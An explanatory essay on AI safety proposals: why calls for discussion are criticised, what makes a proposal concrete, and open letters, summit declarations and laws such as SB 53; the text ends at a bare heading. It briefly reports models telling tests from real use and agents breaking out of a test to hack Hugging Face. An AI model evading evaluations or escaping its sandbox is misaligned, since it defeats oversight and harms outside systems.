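# Why AI safety proposals that only call for discussion are criticised, and what makes a proposal concrete enough to act on

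## What is an AI safety proposal, and when is it fair to call one vague?

An AI safety proposal is a text that recommends, promises or requires a step to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence could do. Companies, governments, researchers, campaigners and employees of AI laboratories write them. The risks range from fraud and cyberattacks to the loss of human control over very capable systems. Governments have discussed such risks at a series of summits, the first of which took place at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve AI companies that published or updated a policy on these risks in 2025. According to the report, most efforts to manage the risks remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

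Many AI safety proposals are criticised because their authors say only that a risk matters and that somebody ought to discuss it. In a call for discussion, the only request is that people debate an issue, study it or give it priority. A concrete proposal specifies who must do what, when or under what condition, how somebody will check it, and what follows if nobody does it. A proposal can fall anywhere between the two. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five American proposals and sets a lower bar, requiring at least a goal and some means of reaching it. It calls a proposal without the means "merely an aspiration".

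Critics tend to call any proposal that falls short "vague". Often the word does not fit, because a proposal can be clear and still fall short.

### The kinds of document

Seven kinds of text come up again and again in this debate.

- An open letter is a public statement that many people sign. In "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported.
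- Governments issue a summit declaration at the end of an international meeting. In the New Delhi Declaration of 2026 they stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", among other things, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.
- In an essay or white paper, one person or organisation argues for a course of action. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a blueprint for a federal AI framework in June 2026, which Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, annotated.
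- A voluntary commitment is a company's or government's statement of what it will itself do, without a law to compel it. Six AI firms signed one with President Trump in September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described.
- A company safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an early example.
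- A bill is a draft law before a legislature. California's SB 53 began as one and became law when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.
- Treaty text is wording for states to adopt between themselves. *Conditional AI Safety Treaty* is the name of one such plan, which researchers recommended in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

The kind of document a proposal appears in does not determine how good the proposal is. A sentence can keep its meaning as it moves from an essay to a pledge to a statute, but who has to obey it changes. Few AI texts have become binding at the international level. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI law, lists only one binding instrument among the international ones it covers.

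### Some technical terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that there is no agreed point at which the frontier begins. Some authors define it by what a model can do. The definition used at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also relies on capability and sets no fixed numerical threshold, because the frontier moves as the technology and its uses change.

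Other authors, especially lawmakers, go by training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into making a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. California's law applies to general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that total, so developers run thousands of chips at once. A count of operations is much easier to apply than a judgement about capability, but it is a useful measure of danger only to the extent that a model's risks grow with the scale of its training.

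Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend. An evaluation is a test that measures a model's capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, or checks for unwanted behaviour. Evaluations have become harder to rely on. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

An outside auditor is a person or organisation, independent of the developer, who examines its models or safeguards. The term alone does not make clear what the auditor may see. Three civil society groups, in a 2023 proposal analysed by Narayanan and colleagues, wanted independent auditors to have full access to a developer's data and to the software interface of its models. The signers of the White House accord agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but they did not agree on a common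 government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

### Four different complaints

A reader may find a proposal disappointing for any of four reasons. The text may be too unclear for people to tell what its authors want. It may be non-binding, so nobody breaks a rule by ignoring it. Outsiders may be unable to check whether anyone has acted on it. Or its authors may ask for too little.

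Reactions to "Pacing the Frontier" show how easily these are confused. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its warnings about advanced AI, commented on the letter clause by clause, and thezvi reprinted and answered his comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Soares objected that the letter was too weak. His overall verdict was that the signers were "softpedaling", describing the danger too mildly, and he doubted that the security measures and oversight they mentioned would be of any use against AI systems able to improve themselves.

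Soares's objection to the phrase "address emerging risks" was about clarity. The public might take it to mean present-day trouble, such as models that break out of a secure test environment, while the signers might mean future systems that replace humanity. The drafters could have met this objection by rewording one line, without asking the government for anything more. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the drafters had made it so on purpose, and were right to. The central request was also deliberately modest. The signers wanted governments to prepare the means of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A critic may think that inadequate, but this limit on the request is reasonably clear.

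The complaint about checking came up in September 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, released a coalition's letter to President Trump, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signers asked him to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier systems. The framework may have been drafted precisely, but people outside the process could not tell because it was unpublished, and better drafting would not have changed that.

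*International Agreements on AI Safety* says that many AI safety initiatives rely on "voluntary commitments or broadly-defined principles". This phrase combines two problems that need different solutions. A legislature can make a voluntary commitment compulsory without changing its wording, and a company can make a broad principle more specific without making it compulsory.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

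Scholars of international relations have faced much the same problem with treaties. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) proposed three scales for rating an agreement.

Obligation is the degree to which the parties are legally bound. It is highest when a text they plainly intended as law imposes an unconditional duty, and lowest when they expressly state that they did not intend the text as law. Drafters can weaken a duty in many ways between these extremes. In the climate convention, for example, states undertook to limit greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own development priorities. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

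Precision is how exactly the wording specifies the conduct that the parties expect of each other. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" leaves much less room for argument than "do not drive recklessly". Abbott and colleagues place wording that makes it "impossible to determine whether conduct complies" at the lowest level of precision.

Delegation is how much authority the parties give outsiders to interpret the rules, settle disputes and carry out the agreement. It ranges from a forum where the parties only negotiate to courts whose decisions bind them.

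The scales can move independently. The table gives some of the ratings that Abbott and colleagues assigned, using only "high" and "low" for simplicity.

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
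| Helsinki Final Act on security and cooperation in Europe (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

AI texts vary in the same way. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to a model for 30 days before its release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The request is voluntary, but it gives an exact period. Officials cut that period from the 90 days in earlier drafts, which made the request much smaller but no less clear.

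Commanding language does not make a text binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 94 requirements that used the word "must", most of them outside hard law (rules with legal force). The United Nations General Assembly has long adopted declarations full of seemingly unconditional duties, though it has no formal power to legislate.

The opposite combination, binding but vague, is common in treaties. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament, and a government can claim to be doing so for decades. California's SB 53 combines exact and open wording. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), its main duties fall on developers that pass 10^26 operations in training a model and have annual revenue above $500 million, which is easy enough to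 determine. Those developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they define the thresholds for deciding whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The duty to publish is binding and clear, but each company decides where the thresholds lie.

Governments can also impose restrictions with hardly any stated rule. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". ARI is an advocacy group, but if its account is right, developers face a real restriction and cannot know in advance how to comply.

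How much vagueness matters depends on who interprets the wording. American courts turned the Sherman Act's brief ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade" into a detailed body of law, case by case. Most international agreements have no such court, and Abbott and colleagues observe that the states bound by an imprecise rule then usually interpret it for themselves. A company that makes a loosely worded safety pledge can do the same if no outsider is entitled to rule on it.

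Three of the four complaints roughly match these scales. An unclear text is low on precision, and a non-binding one is low on obligation. The complaint that nobody can check only partly overlaps with low delegation, because an outsider may have the authority to judge but lack the information, or have the information but lack the authority. No scale covers the complaint that a text asks for too little, because Abbott and colleagues deliberately left the strictness of a rule out of their scheme. They use another driving example to explain why precision is no substitute for strictness. If motorists normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below that, a sign reading "drive slowly" will slow them to 40, but an exact limit of 55 will not slow them.

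A low score is not always a defect. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) applied the three scales to AI and found that softer agreements can be reached faster and adapted more easily, though they put less pressure on the parties to comply.

### The two-outsiders test

The main test of whether a proposal is concrete enough to act on is whether two outsiders who understand the subject and have the relevant facts could agree that someone had, or had not, carried it out.

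The White House accord, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), contains clauses that differ in how easily outsiders could check them. Each company is to designate "an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee its controls. Two outsiders might disagree about the meaning of "independent", but they could look at the board and would probably reach the same answer. Each company is also to implement "robust internal controls". They could study the same controls and still disagree about whether this had been done, because the signers gave no measure of robustness. The request in "Pacing the Frontier" that the US government "support an international effort" is similarly vague, since one outsider might accept a speech as support while the other might look for a budget.

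If the outsiders have all the facts and still disagree, the wording is at fault and "vague" is a fair description. If they would agree once they saw the facts but cannot get them, the problem is access, and the remedy is publication or inspection. A voluntary pledge can pass the test as easily as a statute, and so can a trivial promise. For example, a company that promises to put a single page about safety on its website by Friday has made a concrete promise, though it can fairly be criticised for promising too little.

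## Why are proposals that only call for discussion criticised?

Critics make five arguments against calls for discussion. They say that such calls assign no one a specific task and let signers get credit for concern without giving anything up. A long list of names can hide disagreement about what to do, and governments that have promised only to talk can hardly break that promise. Campaigners can also use up political attention before anyone has written a text that a government could adopt. These arguments fit some cases much better than others, and a few of the best-known letters and declarations were more substantive than critics claim.

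### No addressee

Officials and company managers act on requests that fall within their own jobs. If campaigners address everyone, each reader can agree and leave the work to somebody else. This criticism applies only if the campaigners wanted action and not just agreement.

Two statements from 2023 show how much it matters whether a proposal names who should act. In March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The letter called on "all AI labs" to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The letter therefore specified who should pause, for how long, and roughly which systems were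 covered, but it did not explain how to measure a system's power.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. Everyone could see that the campaign had failed because the signers had said what they wanted and from whom. Some of the criticism had nothing to do with vagueness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did complain that it lacked technical nuance about where to pause.

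In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The objection applies here, because a finance minister who agreed with every word would not know which budget to raise, and a laboratory's chief executive would not know what to stop. But the organisers never presented the statement as a plan. In its newsletter the Center describes it as "acknowledging AI extinction risks", which was enough for people who wanted only an acknowledgement.

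### Credit for concern without cost

One argument is about incentives. The public tends to think better of an executive who admits that a product may be dangerous, and signing a statement with no request doesn't oblige the executive to do anything. An executive can therefore sign it, get the credit and still oppose any specific measure that would be expensive.

The campaign group ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit AI far more capable than people, makes a similar argument. Its *Artificial Guarantees* compares the public statements of AI companies and their leaders with their actions. One entry is about Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. It sets his warning that AI systems could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years beside lobbying against the enforcement of AI safety standards in California.

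Anthropic's objections to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Newsom eventually vetoed, don't necessarily contradict the extinction statement, which Amodei also signed. Somebody can believe that a danger is grave and still think a bill badly designed. Anthropic first asked legislators to remove the provisions for enforcement before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, it told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. But an observer can't use the extinction statement to judge whether Anthropic objected only to the bill's design, because the signers never said which measures would count as treating the risk as a priority. ControlAI can therefore cite the statement to call Anthropic's conduct hypocritical, and Anthropic can cite it to call the same conduct consistent.

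The pause letter of March 2023 was specific enough that readers can compare a signer's conduct with its wording. It asked only for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it, then announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, before the six months were up. Many people took this as proof that his signature had meant nothing. He may have gone against the spirit of the letter, but xAI's first model, released that November, scored below GPT-4 in the company's own comparison.

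### Signatures that hide disagreement

Drafters who want many signatures have a reason to choose broad wording, since each specific demand puts off some potential signers. Readers then take the number of signatures as support for a single policy, although the signers may have had different policies in mind. If a government later picks one of those policies, the coalition may split.

The clearest test is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025, which urged governments to reach "an international agreement on red lines for AI", with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers defined a red line as a use or behaviour of AI that must never be allowed. Three research organisations ran the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The campaign's press release lists the writers Yuval Noah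 Harari and Stephen Fry among the signers, along with senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The signers addressed governments, set a date and insisted on enforcement, which was fairly specific for an open letter, but they did not say what the red lines should be. A critic who also favours regulation complained that the text amounted to a request for good AI governance, which hardly anyone opposes. The organisers had listed some possible red lines in a separate Q&A, including a ban on deploying AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction. The critic answered that existing systems arguably do this already, so the example did not show where the line was. A ban on AI that threatens the jobs of a large part of the population would have looked just as much like a red line, but it would have been a terrible policy. The critic worried more that the signers had very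 different things in mind, and that this would cause conflict later.

One of the organisers replied that putting a specific line into the text would probably have killed the project. Even the core team was unsure of the wording, and the organiser thought some versions would have done more harm than good. Negotiators could settle the lines, and a technical body could then keep the exact thresholds up to date. The organiser also suggested some more specific lines, including one from OpenAI's safety framework. Under that framework, if AI let the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, the company would halt further development until it had adequate safeguards.

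The reply largely concedes the critics' factual point that the signers had not agreed on any line, but argues that agreement could come afterwards. Agreement looks unlikely by the organisers' own deadline, the end of 2026, which is less than three months away.

A month after the red lines campaign began, the Future of Life Institute published a shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". According to the institute's press release, the ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the work has "strong public buy-in". The drafters did not address the statement to anyone or say who should impose the ban, how to recognise forbidden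 work, or how to measure consensus or buy-in. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety covered the statement in its newsletter, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right.

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive and silly. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports his argument that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Such a version would need a measurable stand-in for superintelligence, such as an amount of training compute. It would also need inspections of data centres, including those of rival states, and a response to any country that refused. Each of these choices would probably lose the campaign some supporters.

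Ball later debated the statement with FLI co-founder Max Tegmark on a programme hosted by Liron Shapira. FLI's stated aim partly answers Ball. The drafters wanted "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and people can share that opposition without agreeing on an inspection regime. But as a request for a law, the statement has achieved little in the United States, where it would matter most. In September 2026 President Trump, who now calls AI "super intelligence", told the UN General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

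Organisers can reduce the problem by letting signers explain themselves. "Pacing the Frontier" published signers' personal comments, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlights one from a Google employee who signed despite thinking that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

### Nothing that could count as failure

A promise restrains a government only if it rules something out. A government that promises to continue discussions can keep that promise by holding another meeting, whatever happens to the risk. Critics make this argument mainly against summit declarations.

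Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. They agreed on an agenda of "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern" and "building respective risk-based policies across our countries", and they resolved "to sustain an inclusive global dialogue". Because each government would choose its own policies, it is hard to see how any of them could have breached the declaration.

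Hinton, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other researchers made the complaint before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. They called governments' discussions and first guidelines "simply incommensurate" with the rapid, transformative progress that many experts expected, as the University of Oxford reported in *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. They also estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety.

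The critics were right about the text of the Bletchley declaration, but governments did useful things that it did not require. The British government used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. The participating governments also backed the scientific assessment that grew into the International AI Safety Report. Others soon supplied some of the detail missing from the declaration. About a week after the summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, which centred on a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. The think tank argued that models above this threshold had unknown capabilities and levels of safety, and that the threshold should rise once such models were regarded as safe.

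By the Paris summit in February 2025, the emphasis had moved away from safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. One of its priorities was to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and a government could claim progress on any one of those seven qualities. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

Britain refused to sign the declaration, giving a reason close to the critics' own. A government spokesperson said that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. The United States also refused to sign, but Vice-President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech against excessive regulation, which is almost the opposite objection. Some observers suspected that Britain was just following Washington. The countries that signed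 took on no definite duty, so Britain was no less bound than they were. The summit's most tangible result, a foundation called Current AI, was not about safety. It started with $400 million for AI projects in the public interest.

Lawfare, which covers law and national security, describes the same shift among the Group of Seven, whose leaders took up safety concerns and then scaled them back in favour of messages about prosperity. The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 calls for "industry-led voluntary measures", a request that a company can satisfy by continuing what it already does. Seven months later, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the software platform Hugging Face, a group of national leaders asked for "mandatory" testing instead.

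### Attention spent before a usable text exists

Presidents and legislators have little time for any one subject, and public interest in a danger tends to fade. If campaigners win that interest before they have a draft to offer, officials must write one themselves or turn to something easier.

The opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026 was a test of whether attention to AI is enough to make governments act. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the general debate. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

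On 21 September, 22 leaders signed a short statement initiated by President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the text. The leaders adopted it on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes, and it is not an act of the Assembly. The signers represent 20 countries, because two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. People have therefore been wrong on both counts when they called it a UN declaration by 22 countries.

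The leaders made requests of three groups.

- They called on companies to develop "transparent safety protocols", with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- They called on governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise.
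- They called on UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

Each request is addressed to someone, so the criticism that nobody has a task does not apply here. Some of the wording is still open to the criticism that nothing could count as failure, because one exploratory meeting would satisfy a request to explore. Outsiders could check whether companies test models before release, but companies cannot make testing mandatory for the whole industry. The leaders can propose laws but did not commit to doing so. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the leaders specified no technical thresholds, established no agency and created no compulsory testing regime, and that governments would have to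 negotiate all of this later.

Stubb left at least one of these gaps open on purpose. He would personally prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN system. But the Romanian outlet DCNews reported in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale* that he told Politico the options had to stay open so that people would not reject the idea merely because the UN was involved. Støre hoped that the Group of Seven and Britain's coming G20 presidency would take the matter up.

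Some critics said the leaders had overlooked usable texts that already existed. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on undisturbed. He said the European Union and the American government could act now by enforcing existing European legislation and existing laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable. The Swiss financial site cash.ch reported his remarks in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

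FLI welcomed the leaders' call but wanted it to go further. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads FLI, wrote that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions" (Aguirre, 2026). He listed four for every country to adopt at once: licensing before development and before release; liability for companies and criminal liability for executives; a halt to the most dangerous capabilities; and exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. These are recognisable kinds of law, so they are more specific than a request to explore an institution, but they are not detailed enough to be draft laws. Aguirre did not say who would issue the licences or what a developer would have to show to prove a system "controllable and safe".

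A few days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, his colleague Mark Brakel (2026) called the proposed institution and Amodei and Altman's offers to admit on-site inspectors "excellent first steps, but we need more". He wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI) until research had made it safe. He also asked governments to invest in hardware that could help verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

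The largest obstacle was the lack of support from major governments, which better drafting would not have fixed. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at the launch. Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Both men objected to the aim itself, and a complete treaty text would have given them more provisions to oppose.

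A finished text does not guarantee attention either. ControlAI reports in its *Campaign Statement* that it prepared a full draft bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the British prime minister's office. It is still inviting members of Parliament to introduce the bill.

### The complaint from inside the field

Specialists in AI governance make the same complaint about their own colleagues. When politicians became interested in AI, researchers had plenty of ideas but few requests that a government could carry out. When the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, took its model legislation to officials, they kept asking which Cabinet department should run the new office it proposed. A review of the academic literature would probably never have raised that question. The group's staff found that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an obvious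 candidate, was not a regulator and did not want enforcement work. They eventually concluded that the Commerce Department would have to create a new office.

One advocate who drew on that experience estimated that the field had at least three researchers for every advocate. The advocate argued that this had led to a backlog of "orphaned" policies, which researchers had proposed but nobody was promoting to the people who could adopt them, and listed eleven. For instance, researchers had suggested in 2020 that AI companies promise in advance to share out most of any enormous profits, and had sketched the brackets, but nobody had written the clause for a company's charter. Others had called for an emergency hotline between governments for AI incidents without settling who would staff it, which incidents it would cover, or what the United States should do if China did not answer.

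The advocate gave an example of the missing detail. A researcher might write that the government could require owners of advanced AI chips to register the chips' locations. A legislator can do more with a proposal that the Department of Energy hire three full-time staff to collect and analyse annual reports on the location of every chip of two named models. The second version takes more work and is easier to attack, because critics can object to the number of staff or the choice of department. The advocate saw having to make such choices as the point of drafting, since it exposes practical problems while there is still time to fix them.

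A commenter disagreed that a backlog is a fault. They argued that policies differ enormously in value and some that look promising turn out to be impractical or harmful, so a healthy field should discard most of its ideas before anyone drafts them. The commenter, who claimed no professional expertise in policy, went quickly through the list and judged only three of the eleven to be clearly good and important: the hotline, the monitoring of computing power, and a waiver so that companies could discuss safety standards without breaking competition law. They thought insurance requirements might encourage recklessness and easier visas for AI researchers might let in spies.

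The advocate accepted that researchers should propose five or ten times as many policies as they draft, but objected to their spending five or ten times as much effort on proposing. Having an idea ought to be quick, while turning it into a usable document is slow. By this point the two agreed that ideas needed filtering, but the advocate still complained that no organisation was comparing them, choosing a few and writing the legislation. One of the commenter's three favourites came closer to reality in September 2026, when the United States and China reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents.

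## Can a general call for action still be useful?

Specific agreements sometimes grow out of general ones. In 1985 governments promised to protect the ozone layer without limiting any chemicals, and two years later two dozen countries agreed to halve their use of the most damaging chemicals. Defenders of general calls for action on AI hope for something similar, and argue that a loose text can be the right one to start with. They give several reasons, which support different kinds of text.

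### Agreeing on a goal before the means

Negotiators who try to settle every disagreement at once may fail to agree on anything. They can instead reach what the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement", which leaves some of their disagreements unresolved. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" as examples and considers agreement on them crucial to making a constitution. Delegates can vote for the phrase even if they would argue for months about whether it protects a particular pamphlet. By the same reasoning, the heads of AI laboratories and their critics could sign the extinction statement of 2023 together and argue later about what it required of them.

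The comparison is imperfect because judges decide case by case what a constitution's abstract phrases mean, and nobody does this for an open letter or a summit declaration.

Sunstein's idea also supports concrete proposals, perhaps more strongly. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) emphasised cases where people agree on a particular result but not on the principle behind it. Two judges may both rule that a city must let a march go ahead, one because she values liberty and the other because he distrusts the police. Sunstein observes that when people in legal disputes disagree about an abstraction, they become more specific. A campaigner could do the same by asking for one particular test before release, which people might support for different reasons.

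In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy. They worried about a split between researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and researchers who study the dangers of much more advanced systems. They thought the two groups could back the same policies without agreeing on which danger matters more. For example, both might want scientists to take more care in publishing research that others could misuse, one group because of criminals and misinformation and the other because of the open development of very powerful AI.

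Stix and Maas also argue for acting soon, because people's ideas about a young field are not yet fixed, and policymakers who see experts quarrelling may start to treat them as competing interest groups. They think the nanotechnology community lost political influence through public quarrels in the early 2000s. They contrast it with the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists stayed in touch with officials and Soviet colleagues, maintained a high level of consensus on concrete policy goals, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

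The same paper contains the best argument against a vague coalition. Stix and Maas warn that such an agreement can break down suddenly because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short a debate that would have led both groups to prefer a better policy. In the worst case, the partners would agree only on a principle such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", and not on a policy such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They would then have stopped discussing their differences without achieving anything, which Stix and Maas call a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario".

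The argument therefore works for coalitions whose members support the same policy for different reasons. It fits the signers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* less well, because they shared a broad reason for wanting limits on AI but had not agreed on any particular limit.

### Settling the details too early

A legislator who writes an exact rule for a technology that is changing quickly may end up regulating the wrong thing. One think tank proposed 10^25 floating-point operations as its main threshold in November 2023, and less than two years later California chose a figure ten times higher. If developers find ways to build dangerous models with much less training, neither threshold will cover those models.

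In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow analyses when it is worth settling a law's details in advance. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. For example, "Do not train a model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence" is a rule, and "Take reasonable care when you train a powerful model" is a standard. A rule takes more work to write because somebody has to investigate the subject first. A standard takes more work to use because each company must work out what it requires, and each official must do so again when judging the company.

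Suppose, with invented figures, that a good rule on pre-release testing costs $1 million to research and draft, and a standard costs $200,000. Applying the rule to one model costs $10,000, and applying the standard costs $50,000 because lawyers and engineers have to argue about what was reasonable. The rule costs $800,000 more at the start and saves $40,000 each time, so it pays for itself after 20 models. In general, a rule is cheaper when

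number of cases × saving per case > extra cost of drafting.

If ten models a year come under the law for five years, there will be 50 cases. The result depends on how often technical change forces the drafters to start again, which costs $1 million each time.

| Times the drafters must replace the rule | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $1.5 million | $2.7 million |
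| Once | $2.5 million | $2.7 million |
| Twice | $3.5 million | $2.7 million |

With these figures, a rule is worth writing if it lasts for about half the period, and a standard is better if the subject changes faster. The calculation leaves out the largest loss, the harm done when a rule allows something dangerous or forbids something harmless. Including that harm would strengthen the case for waiting if the drafters know little now and expect to learn quickly, but weaken it if one mistake under a loose standard could be catastrophic.

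Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can be simple or complex, and so can the test that a judge eventually applies under a standard. Even if it is too early for a complex rule, it may not be too early for a simple one, such as a duty to report serious accidents within a fixed number of days.

None of this gives much support to a call for discussion, because a standard, unlike such a call, is legally binding. A company that ignores a duty of reasonable care can lose in court, even though nobody defined reasonable care in advance. The argument from uncertainty supports leaving some wording open and giving a court or regulator the power to decide what it means.

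### Releasing a rough version and revising it

Another defence comes from the way technology companies work. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) starts from the problem that the risks of AI are still poorly understood, so early regulation may be badly designed, but research thorough enough to improve it could take decades. American nuclear regulators can estimate the probability of damage to a reactor's core, and drug regulators can require trials with defined measures of health. There is no comparable way to study how much a future AI system would help someone build a biological weapon. Solid evidence may not be available until such a system exists, when the danger may already exist too.

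Karnofsky's partial answer is to treat safety policies like early software. A company publishes a rough version, tries it and fixes what goes wrong. He sees this happening already in companies' promises to add particular safeguards if their models reach particular capabilities. He concedes that many of these promises are "relatively vague" and lack extensive justification, and compares them to a "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that people can use. Google DeepMind, for instance, called its 2024 safety framework exploratory and expected it to change a great deal. Karnofsky would like critics to focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies, and whether they list the open questions and eventually answer them.

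This is a useful test, and outsiders can apply it by counting revisions and comparing lists of questions. But software improves because its makers find out quickly when it fails, as customers complain or leave. A weak safety policy may show no fault for years if the accident it should prevent is rare, and a company under commercial pressure may weaken the policy when revising it. Quick revision helps only if the company learns something between versions and somebody outside can object when the new version is weaker.

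Karnofsky defends rough first drafts, but his argument applies only to proposals concrete enough to try out. Engineers can try out a policy that requires a certain test at a certain point, and learn from it even if the test is crude, but they can't do that with a statement that safety should be a priority.

### Political will and drafts

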